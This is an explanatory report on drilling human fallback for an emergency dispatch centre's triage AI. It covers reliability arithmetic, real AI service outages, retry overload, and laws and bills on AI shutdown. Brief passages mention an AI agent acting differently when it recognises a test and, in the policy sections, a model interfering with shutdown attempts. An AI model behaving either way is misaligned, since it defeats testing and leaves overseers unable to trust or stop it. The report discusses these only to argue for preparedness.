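Timing each drill gives more information than marking it only as a pass or a fail. Suppose twelve handovers take nine minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and the limit is 15 minutes. If handover times follow a bell curve, the centre can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one handover in 20 would exceed the limit. It would need 59 passes in a row to make the same claim from pass-or-fail results alone. The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, though, because a handover in which nobody can find the password may take an hour, and twelve normal drills give little evidence of how often that happens.

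A failed drill weakens the evidence from earlier drills, because the centre will fix whatever went wrong and those drills tested the system before the fix. If the centre changed nothing, it could still claim a failure rate below one in ten after 46 drills with a single failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without any failure arising from it.

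### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

By the same arithmetic, testing would take far too long to show that a system almost never fails. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did the calculation for software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait about ten billion hours for a single failure, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

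Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Testers tend to meet the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

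A dispatch centre has more modest needs. Engineers cannot practically use live drills to show that fewer than one handover in a hundred fails, but they can easily show this for the parts that run without people. If an injected fault and the automatic transfer of a call take 90 seconds in a copy of the system, they can complete 299 runs in seven and a half hours. Butler and Finelli accept that their argument does not cover systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Ashmore also argues, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case, and that only following a standard could miss chances to reduce risk.

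Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by how trustworthy the test set-up is, including the part that decides whether each answer was right. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

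Suppose the example centre thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its copy differs from the real system in some way that matters. Successful runs in the copy, however many, can't by themselves give it much more than 90% confidence in the real handover. Such doubts are reasonable even after careful work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong". A few live drills that check whether the copy behaves like the real system are therefore more useful than another thousand runs in the copy.

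### Skill, shift teams and repeated drills

The table of successes applies only if every handover has the same chance of failing and one result doesn't affect another, and neither is true when people are involved.

Dispatchers may lose skill between drills, although nobody has measured how fast. Suppose that the handover failure rate rises steadily from 5% just after a drill to 25% six months later. An unannounced drill every six months would measure the 25%, the highest rate in the cycle. If the centre ran a refresher course the day before, the drill would measure a rate close to 5%. In an outage at a random moment, handover would fail 15% of the time on average. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability changes over time needs even more testing than one whose failure probability stays constant, because testers have to measure it at each point.

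The way skill fades also affects how often to drill. The formula $\lambda T/2$ assumes that breakage is equally likely in any week. If skill instead holds up for three months and then drops sharply, drills every two months would prevent the problem almost entirely, and drills every six months would leave the team weak for half the time. The centre can look for such a drop by varying the gap between drills and comparing the team's drill times.

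Drills with the same people provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the centre has four shift teams and always drills the Tuesday day shift. Twelve successes show that this team can take over, but the Saturday night team may never have seen the paper forms. If the centre divides the twelve drills equally, each team has only three successes, and its failure probability could still be as high as 63%. To show that each team fails less than once in ten, the centre would need 116 successful drills, which would take almost ten years at one a month.

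It's still better to spread the drills across teams, because a team that has never practised is more likely to have a serious gap, and a first drill is good at finding one. A team that would fail half the time has an 88% chance of failing at least one of three drills. The centre should also vary the hour and the fault, since dispatchers who rehearse the same scenario twelve times mostly get better at that scenario.

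### Retesting after a model change

An AI vendor may replace its model several times a year. If the example centre drills every month and the model changes every three months, no model goes through more than three drills. Live drills therefore can't provide enough evidence about a particular model, and most of the evidence has to come from faster tests.

A good record with the old model isn't strong evidence about the new one either. Engineers in other fields often rely on small improvements to a trusted design, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. A vendor's description of an update as minor is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic's coding tool, for example, got worse after a single added instruction.

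Some of the evidence still holds after an update, because a new model doesn't make dispatchers slower at working on paper or disconnect the phone lines. But it can change how often the AI is wrong, which mistakes it makes and how confident it sounds, so the centre has to check again whether its software and staff would notice a failure. Even an improvement can weaken the fallback. If the new model handles 60% of calls instead of 40%, an outage sends 50% more calls back to the same dispatchers than before.

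The centre can choose its tests according to what has changed.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Staff can work on paper; calls can route around the AI | All known-answer calls; 299 runs with injected faults; the limits for every alarm; a drill with actors and wrong suggestions |
| New instructions for the same model | The same, plus most results on crashes and delays | All known-answer calls; injected wrong answers |
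| New phone or network software | The model's accuracy | Routing around the AI, first in the copy and then for five minutes live |
| AI takes more calls or new types of call | Automatic switching, if the software is unchanged | Staffing calculation; a simulated busy hour; a live AI-off drill |
| New backup model | The main model's accuracy | Switching to the backup; a count of mistakes that both models make |

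Most of this testing can be done in a night or two before the update goes live. Even the 555 test calls needed to detect a small fall in accuracy, at ten seconds each, take about an hour and a half in a copy of the system. The drill with actors needs real staff and can follow within a few weeks, with the AI limited to giving advice until then.

Tying tests to updates also makes each test more useful, because updates are probably a common cause of hidden breakage. Suppose the fallback still broke once every five years on average, but always because of one of the four updates made each year. Quarterly tests held midway between updates would leave it broken 2.5% of the time. Holding each test the day after an update would reduce that to about 0.05%. In practice, fallbacks also break for other reasons, such as staff leaving, so the centre still needs some drills on dates not tied to updates.

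All of this depends on the centre knowing when the model changes. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice and to keep the old version available for a set period, perhaps two months. The centre can then update the main system first and keep the old model as the backup, so that a fault in the new version doesn't affect both at once. It should also run the known-answer calls every day, because the bugs that degraded Anthropic's service in 2025 occurred without a new model release.

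## How unplanned failures differ from planned ones

In a drill, the example centre chooses the date, the fault and the number of calls, and everything it hasn't deliberately broken keeps working. In a real failure, the centre chooses none of these, and other systems may fail at the same time. Recent failures of AI services provide good examples of the difficulties that drills leave out, some of which the centre can add to its own.

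### Several providers can fail together

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all stopped working for some users. Outages at one provider are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. In Pacific time, the main events were these:

- 6:26. Anthropic began investigating errors in three Claude models, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of its status record.
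- 6:30. Grok went down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).
- 7:43. A routing error cut off some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI had a fix in place at 8:17, but a second period of errors followed.
- 9:16. Claude recovered.

Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok (some reports still call it xAI), confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of one SpaceXAI site in Memphis, according to *Colossus 1* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) says Anthropic also shares a second site there with SpaceXAI. However, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous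 outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause.

A common cause is still the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. If two unrelated providers each had one outage a month at random times, two outages would start within four minutes of each other about once in 450 years. Such coincidences are more frequent in practice, because outages probably cluster in working hours and anyone who looks back over enough providers will find a match, but a four-minute gap is still hard to attribute to chance.

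OpenAI's failure looks separate, because it started over an hour later and the company gave a cause of its own. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people were moving to OpenAI as a backup. Nobody has confirmed this, but a sudden move could overload any backup provider. For example, a provider with room for 20% more traffic would fail if it received a quarter of the traffic from a failed rival of the same size. A drill can't reveal this, because it moves only one customer's traffic.

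A dispatch centre that used Claude for triage and Grok as its backup could have lost both that morning, even though they come from different companies. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* points out that switching models does little to help when several services fail at once. The centre can ask each vendor which data centres its model runs in, and pay the backup provider to reserve capacity. At least one drill should switch off every outside model together, leaving only the fixed rules, any model that runs inside the centre, and people.

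A system should also check that its backup works before switching to it. Duke University's IT office first confirmed a problem with OpenAI in its service log (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026), then added Claude at 8:29 Pacific time, two hours after Anthropic had started investigating. Someone who relied on the log before then might have moved from ChatGPT to a service that was already failing. Regular test calls to the backup would prevent that mistake.

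### Demand can rise as capacity falls

The centre runs its live drill on a quiet shift to protect callers. In a real emergency, a single storm may both cut the network and double the number of calls.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The blackout disabled traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

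Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. It has about 70 remote assistants in total, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them had been on duty and helping only these vehicles, each would have had about 12 cars, which is manageable only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, totaling more than 50 hours.

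The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that stopped Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and public transport, told the regulator that San Francisco's records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were in effect rehearsals, but they didn't show what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help in the same afternoon.

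A triage AI that passes doubtful calls to people has the same weakness. In the staffing example, 60 calls arrive an hour, the AI takes 24, and three dispatchers can handle 45. If the AI normally passes one in ten of its calls to the dispatchers, they receive about 38 an hour and keep up. If a blackout makes callers describe unfamiliar problems and the AI passes on half of its calls, the dispatchers receive 48 and start to fall behind, although no equipment has failed. If the blackout also increases the number of calls by half, they receive 72, and the queue grows by 27 callers an hour.

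Waymo is giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the backlog, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are most unusual. A centre that made its AI more confident in a storm would face the same trade-off, with less room for error. It would do better to put calls the AI is unsure about in a separate queue, like the returning crash callers.

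Waymo also paused its service and told its cars to pull over, which a dispatch centre can't do. But the centre can rehearse for a worse night than any it has had. After playing the calls from its worst night to off-duty dispatchers, it can play them again twice as fast, with half of the AI's calls marked as uncertain, and note the number of calls per hour at which the service stops meeting its limits. It can then ask the neighbouring county for help when real calls reach that rate.

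The link between demand and failure also makes a failure more likely to come at a busy time. Suppose storms account for 1% of hours. If the AI failed at random, one failure in 100 would happen during a storm, but if storms caused half of the failures, about half would happen during one. A centre that drills only on quiet shifts is preparing for an AI that fails at random.

### Routine changes can start a failure

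In a drill, engineers usually change nothing except what they are deliberately making fail, so that they can tell what caused any problem. But many real failures begin while somebody is making a change.

OpenAI's incident reports (OpenAI, 2026) give the causes of its failures. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI lost one copy of a database when its cloud provider took it offline for scheduled maintenance. On 4 March, its scheduling system ran a large batch of queued infrastructure jobs at once, which reduced the capacity available to its models. On 2 June, a settings change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared system until it used up that system's capacity. On 14 July, OpenAI changed how it routed web traffic and sent too much of it to too few servers. Five days later, it lost another database copy to cloud maintenance.

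Two more incidents followed that month. On 23 July, a provider's maintenance system extended routine work to network devices it should not have touched, and cut traffic into and out of one of the regions OpenAI uses. On 25 July, OpenAI installed settings that didn't match the version of a service already running. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted that as the company's fourth incident in four days.

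All seven of these failures began with maintenance, a change of settings or queued jobs, and none began with a machine wearing out. Seven reports from one company can't show how common this is elsewhere, but they suggest that a centre which tests only for dead servers is unprepared for failures like these.

The July database failure also shows why a repair needs its own test. After the February outage, OpenAI promised more database capacity and better routing between regions. Five months later, a similar loss during maintenance still disrupted ChatGPT for almost an hour. The July fault was in an internal identity service's database, which may not have been the one OpenAI had strengthened.

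A dispatch centre's contract should require the vendor to give notice of maintenance as well as model changes. The centre can then schedule some AI-off drills during maintenance. If the maintenance goes wrong, people will already be taking the calls, and the reserve dispatchers and an engineer will be in the building. This doesn't help with changes the vendor considers too small to announce, or with a maintenance system that goes beyond its instructions, as happened on 23 July.

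### The switch, the helpline and the repair can fail

Before a drill, the engineer who will route calls around the AI has usually checked that the controls work. In a real outage, the controls may depend on the system that has failed. OpenAI's failures on 4 February and 25 July both affected authentication, the service that checks who is logging in. If the example centre's engineer had to log in to a vendor's website to turn off the AI, a failure like these would leave the AI connected. The centre needs a switch in its own phone system that works without the vendor. It should test the switch with the vendor's login page blocked and the usual engineer at home.

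The event that causes a failure can also make it hard to reach the people who could help. During the San Francisco blackout, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department said its dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

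A drill won't reveal this weakness if the vendor knows the date and has an engineer waiting by the phone. The centre should ring the vendor's emergency number unannounced on an ordinary night and time how long the vendor takes to answer. This test puts no callers at risk. The centre should also run one simulation in which nobody at the vendor answers.

Repairs can fail after they seem to have worked. On 25 July, OpenAI's engineers removed the faulty settings by 2:50 a.m. and tried to block them from returning. The block failed because of a bug, an automatic program reinstalled the settings, and a second outage began at 4:24 a.m., 94 minutes after the first ended. On 23 July, service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic protection against traffic attacks started dropping OpenAI's traffic. This second wave lasted until 2:26 p.m., about three hours after the initial recovery. The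 ChatGPT failure on 3 September also came in two parts.

Most drills end with a single return to normal. In the example centre's plan, the reserve dispatchers go home once the AI is handling its full share. After an outage like the one on 25 July, the reserves might have left before the second failure. Keeping them for two hours after the AI resumes the last type of call it handles would have covered that failure. In a simulation, the organisers can make the AI fail again half an hour after it comes back, preferably while staff are still typing in their paper forms.

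Some repairs also require work from the user. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex remotely might need to pair their mobile devices again. A dispatch centre should therefore check every desk and device after an outage, even if the vendor says the service is back.

### Retries can keep a system down

When a request fails, most software sends it again. This works well if one request in a thousand fails, but if all requests fail together, the repeats can overload the system and keep it from recovering even after the original fault is gone.

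Suppose a regional triage server can process 100 requests a minute and normally receives 60. If the phone software gets no answer within ten seconds, it tries again, up to three times. The server works through requests in the order they arrive, including those whose senders have already given up. Suppose the server then stops for five minutes.

1. About 1,140 requests pile up, because the software sends almost every one four times.
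2. The server restarts in perfect health, with more than 11 minutes of old work ahead of it.
3. Every new request waits behind that work for longer than ten seconds, so the software sends it four times as well.
4. The server now receives 240 requests a minute and can process 100. The queue grows, and practically every answer arrives too late to use.

If $\lambda$ new requests arrive each minute, the software repeats each one up to $r$ times, and the server can process $C$ a minute, the service stays down when

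$$\lambda(1+r) > C$$

Here $60 \times 4 = 240$, which is well above 100. At night, with 20 new requests a minute, the total is at most 80, so the server clears its backlog of about 380 requests in 19 minutes and recovers without help. A drill at 4 a.m. would therefore make this five-minute fault look harmless, even though it would disable the service at noon.

OpenAI's February outage followed the early part of this loop. With one database copy missing, the remaining copies slowed down under the extra load, requests failed, and other internal services retried them, which added more load. At the peak, about 18% of requests failed. The outage lasted 53 minutes and ended after OpenAI added database connections and moved traffic elsewhere. OpenAI's report is good evidence that retries made the outage worse, but not that they prolonged it after the cause had gone, because it doesn't give the time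 when the missing copy returned.

Engineers can break the loop in several ways. The server can discard requests that are more than ten seconds old. A circuit breaker can stop all requests until the queue is empty. The phone software can limit repeats to one for every ten new requests, which keeps the load at 66 a minute. Waiting longer between attempts, a popular remedy, helps with short faults but isn't enough here, because the load eventually returns to 240 a minute if the software still sends each request four times.

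Callers who hear silence also retry by hanging up and ringing again, and no software setting can stop that. A recorded message telling people to stay on the line may help.

To test for the loop, engineers have to run a copy of the system at peak load, with phone software that retries as the real software does. They inject the fault, remove it and keep measuring, because the problem shows only after the fault is gone. The system passes only if it recovers within a set time of the fault's removal, perhaps five minutes.

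### Partial, misleading and deliberate failures

An AI-off drill switches the AI off completely, but an unplanned failure can be partial. When ChatGPT partially failed on 4 February, more than four in five requests still succeeded even at the worst moment. The failure didn't affect OpenAI's service for other companies' software, which a dispatch vendor would normally use, but some of the centre's existing detectors could miss a similar failure in a triage AI.

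Take the rule that raises an alarm after three missed heartbeats in a row. If each heartbeat fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of heartbeats before three consecutive misses is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

With $p = 0.18$, this gives 208 heartbeats, or about 35 minutes at one every ten seconds. A circuit breaker that waits for three failed calls in a row would need 208 calls, or about five hours at 42 calls an hour. The centre can solve this by also counting misses over a longer period. In five minutes, an AI failing at this rate would miss about five of 30 heartbeats, while a healthy one would miss almost none. Testers should therefore inject faults that affect one request in five, as well as faults that affect every request.

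Error messages can also point to the wrong cause. During the June incident, OpenAI's system told Codex users that they had sent too many requests, when in fact the service that counts requests had become unhealthy. It took about 49 minutes to correct this. A dispatch engineer who received the same message might spend that time reducing the centre's own traffic. In a simulation, the organisers can give the engineer a false error message and see whether calls still move to people within the time limit. The calls should still move, because the decision to switch doesn't require a correct diagnosis.

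Silent failures give no error message, so the centre needs the drill with actors and false suggestions. An AI agent may also act differently when it recognises a test, so good results on obviously artificial calls may not carry over to real ones.

An attacker is harder to imitate because drill organisers choose a quiet hour and leave the backup working, while an attacker can disable both the main system and the backup on New Year's Eve. In a discussion exercise, the centre can ask a security specialist to choose when the failure happens and which two systems are lost. This usually reveals whether the emergency phone numbers and instructions are stored on one of the lost systems. Dispatchers need an up-to-date paper copy of them within reach.

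### Failures that last longer than a shift

Four of OpenAI's seven failures lasted less than an hour, and the longest lasted 6 hours 42 minutes. An eight-hour drill would be long enough to cover any of them, but not the ransomware attack that Larsen and colleagues studied, which disrupted two hospitals for about four days.

An AI can also be unavailable for weeks if the vendor withdraws a model, loses a court case or goes out of business. The dispatch software would still work, so the centre wouldn't need paper, but people would have to take all 60 calls an hour. Four dispatchers could only just match that rate, so the centre would need at least five, two more than usual. If calls came at this rate all day, with three shifts a day, the centre would have to fill 84 extra shifts in two weeks. That would take nine more people working up to ten shifts each. The trainers and administrators who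 help out in a drill can't fill this gap, because they would have to abandon their own jobs.

No centre will switch off its AI for two weeks to test its rota, but in about a day a manager can write the rota and ask the people on it whether they would be available. The centre can also put a second model through the full set of known-answer and fault tests in advance. If the first model becomes unavailable, the second can then start within days, at first only giving advice, and the centre avoids a hurried purchase. The second model must come from another company and should not run in the same building as the first.

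### Comparing drill results with real outages

A centre can find out how much its drills overstate its readiness by recording real outages in the same way as drills and comparing the results. Suppose the handover to people succeeded in all 12 drills but failed in two of five real outages. The failure rate is 40% for the real outages alone, but 12% (two in 17) when they are combined with the drills.

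The difference could still be luck. If drills and outages had the same chance of failure, both failures would fall among the five real outages about 7% of the time, since

$$\frac{5 \times 4}{17 \times 16} \approx 0.07$$

That isn't proof, but the centre shouldn't wait for more failures before acting. It should plan with the worse figure and look for what the two real failures had in common, such as the time of day or the shift team.

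The comparison is fair only if the records of drills and real outages count the same things. In Oakland's 2023 power cut, the backup generator's engine started but the switch failed. A record that covered only the engine would have counted that outage as a success, just as it would a test that only started the engine. The dispatch centre should record detection, the switch, the handover and the return to normal separately. It also has to log outages that caused no trouble, or the failure rate in real outages will look worse than it is.

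Public reporting would let centres learn from each other's real failures, but companies can be reluctant to provide it. In January 2026, a Waymo representative said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By March, city officials were citing Waymo's own data on the nearly 1,600 stoppages. KQED reported that a city supervisor has since asked about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July.

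### What the centre can add to its drills

Most of these additions belong in simulations or a copy of the system, because they would make a live drill more dangerous for callers. The organisers should first add one difficulty at a time, so they can tell which one caused a problem, and combine them later.

| Difference in a real failure | What an ordinary drill misses | What the centre can add |
|---|---|---|
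| Several providers fail together | Shared buildings, and other customers rushing to the same backup | Switch off every outside model at once; ask where each model runs; reserve capacity |
| Demand rises as the AI fails | Queues that form only at high load | Calls from the worst night at double speed, with the AI unsure about half of its share |
| A routine change starts it | Faults caused by maintenance or new settings | Hold some AI-off drills during the vendor's maintenance |
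| The switch or the helpline fails | Controls that need the vendor's login, and phones that nobody answers | Block the login page; ring the emergency number unannounced |
| The failure returns | Reserves who have already gone home | A second failure half an hour after recovery |
| Retries overload the system | A system that stays down after the fault has gone | Full load with real retry settings, measured after the fault ends |
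| Only some requests fail, or the error message is wrong | Alarms that need several failures in a row, and time lost on diagnosis | Faults in one request out of five; false error messages |
| Somebody causes it on purpose | The worst hour, with the backup disabled too | A security specialist who chooses the time and two systems to lose |
| It lasts for days or weeks | Tired staff and an empty rota | A written two-week rota; a replacement model tested in advance |

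## Laws, standards and proposals on failure testing

The example centre would run nearly all of these drills by choice. Laws require some power companies and banks to test their backups, but the European Union's AI Act, the main law on AI in emergency dispatch, doesn't require a centre to practise working without its AI.

### Rules on testing backups

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

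A backup plan is therefore optional under the Act, and nobody has to exercise it. The developer must test the AI before selling it. The dispatch centre must have trained people oversee the AI and must suspend it if it becomes dangerous, but the centre doesn't have to show that it could answer its calls without the AI. In the staffing example, three dispatchers who can handle 45 calls an hour could still face 60 even if the stop button worked.

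Two other sectors have stricter rules. NERC's standard EOP-008 applies to the organisations that run North America's high-voltage grid, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. The table compares these two rules with the AI Act and with the Santa Barbara sheriff's procedure for losing its dispatch software.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must test | How often | Does it name loss of the AI? |
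|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers of high-risk AI | The AI itself | Before sale | Only as a fault to design for |
| NERC EOP-008 | Grid operators | The move to backup control, then at least two hours of running on it | Yearly | No |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Critical systems, continuity plans and the switch to backups | At least yearly; for selected firms, simulated attacks on live systems every three years | No |
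| Santa Barbara procedure | One sheriff's dispatch centre | Staff's knowledge of the procedure, and whether it works | Yearly | No |

EOP-008 is the best model for dispatch, because it requires grid operators to record how long the changeover takes and then do real work from the backup control room. But if both control rooms used the same AI, a grid operator could pass the test every year even if its staff never worked without that AI. A bank could likewise pass its yearly test by switching to a second data centre that runs the same AI model.

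DORA also requires firms to retest their continuity plans after a substantial change to a critical system. That could cover a new AI model, although a firm might argue that a vendor's minor update doesn't count. The simulated attacks show that regulators will accept some risk to customers in a live test. But a bank can usually repeat a failed payment, so the regulators' acceptance is a weak argument for taking the same risk with emergency calls.

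The guidance that deals most directly with the loss of an AI system is voluntary and does not require operators to hold drills. In December 2025, CISA and security agencies from several other countries published this guidance as a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to plan for the AI's failure and warn that staff may lose manual skills.

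### Britain's shutdown clause

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security rules to more organisations. Many data centres, for example, would have to take security measures and report serious incidents, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a power to shut AI down. His amendment, new clause 12, had eleven other sponsors, including Conservatives and a Plaid Cymru MP, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it.

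The clause would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A security or operational problem had compromised an important network or information system.
- The AI had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

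The clause would have required data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold "regular emergency exercises". Failing to do so would have been an offence. The exercises were meant only to ensure that a shutdown order "can be received safely and implemented". The clause set no interval between them, and it would not have required the dispatch centres and hospitals that use the AI to practise working without it.

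New clause 11, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record, came closer to requiring fallback tests. Operators of essential services and their critical suppliers, among others, would have had to test the resilience of their systems regularly, record the results and repairs, and show the records to their regulator on request. The clause didn't mention AI. Each organisation would have decided how often to test based on the risks it had identified, so a centre that hadn't noticed how much it relied on its AI could have left a very long time between tests.

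Neither clause was among the three amendments that MPs voted down on 16 June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The House of Commons then passed the bill. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

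The government was still adding to the bill in October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October for studying how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations to follow. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such tests might find dangerous models, but they wouldn't show whether a dispatch centre could manage without its AI model.

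Another government amendment could affect a dispatch centre more directly. The vendor directions in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if they saw a risk to national security. The order would have to allow a reasonable time for any action it required, and ministers would normally consult the provider first. The amendment doesn't explicitly require the provider to test a replacement, but a centre that already knows how long its tests take, including a drill with real staff, could ask for that much time during the consultation.

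### The American kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress. By 5 October, the bill had at least eleven cosponsors from both parties but no recorded vote, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk.

The bill text Lieu published covers companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These thresholds would exempt a dispatch centre, as well as a small vendor that builds call triage on a large company's model.

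The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as an AI interfering with a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

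The bill mentions fallback only as something for the department to consider when it writes the rules. One possible measure is moving operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It could turn these considerations into duties, but the bill doesn't require it to, nor does it require companies or their customers to hold drills. The bill requires an audit only after a company has carried out an order, so the first full test of the switch could be a real emergency.

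Under one provision of the bill, a technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would make voluntary tests easier, because a company could find that its switch doesn't work and repair it in that time without a fine. However, freedom of information laws wouldn't cover non-public information that companies submit under the bill, so a dispatch centre would probably have to get test results from its vendor.

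### Why shutdown powers need tested fallbacks

A shutdown order would affect every customer of a model at once. If the example centre planned to send overflow calls to the neighbouring county, and that county used the same model, both centres would be short of staff. They should therefore hold at least one AI-off simulation together.

The order could also last much longer than an ordinary outage. Under the American bill, the company would have to notify users as soon as practicable after the order, but nobody would have to warn them beforehand. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to decide, with the order in force throughout. The centre could therefore be without its AI for a week even if the company won. If it needed two extra dispatchers on each of three daily shifts, the centre would have to fill 42 extra shifts that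 week.

Untested fallbacks could also make officials reluctant to use their power to shut a model down. Suppose hundreds of dispatch centres use a model that has started to interfere with attempts to shut it down. If nobody knows whether the centres can manage without it, an official must weigh the danger of leaving it on against an unknown number of unanswered emergency calls. She may wait, and the model may do more harm while she does. If most centres have recently completed an AI-off drill, she can estimate the harm from a shutdown and act sooner.

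Preparing for such orders is reasonable even if they are very rare, because most of the preparation is the same as for an ordinary outage, and the joint simulation and one-week rota add little to the cost. Governments can also cut off access to AI without a new kill switch law. During the June debate in the Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited a recent US government decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A British dispatch centre that depended on that model would have needed its fallback.

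Governments have started to rehearse AI emergencies, but not the failure of AI systems in critical services. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks.

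The officials proposed restricting access to the model, among other measures, but Shamir and colleagues do not list preparing the services that would lose access as a priority. A future exercise could add this by having officials order a shutdown and then giving them reports from hospitals and dispatch centres over the next three days.

### Proof that a service can run for 72 hours without AI

The proposal on human fallback in chemical plants would require a plant to show that it can run safely for 72 hours without AI. A plant that had a manual but had never tried to follow it would fail. Managers would have to measure how long it takes to reach safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in an AI-off drill.

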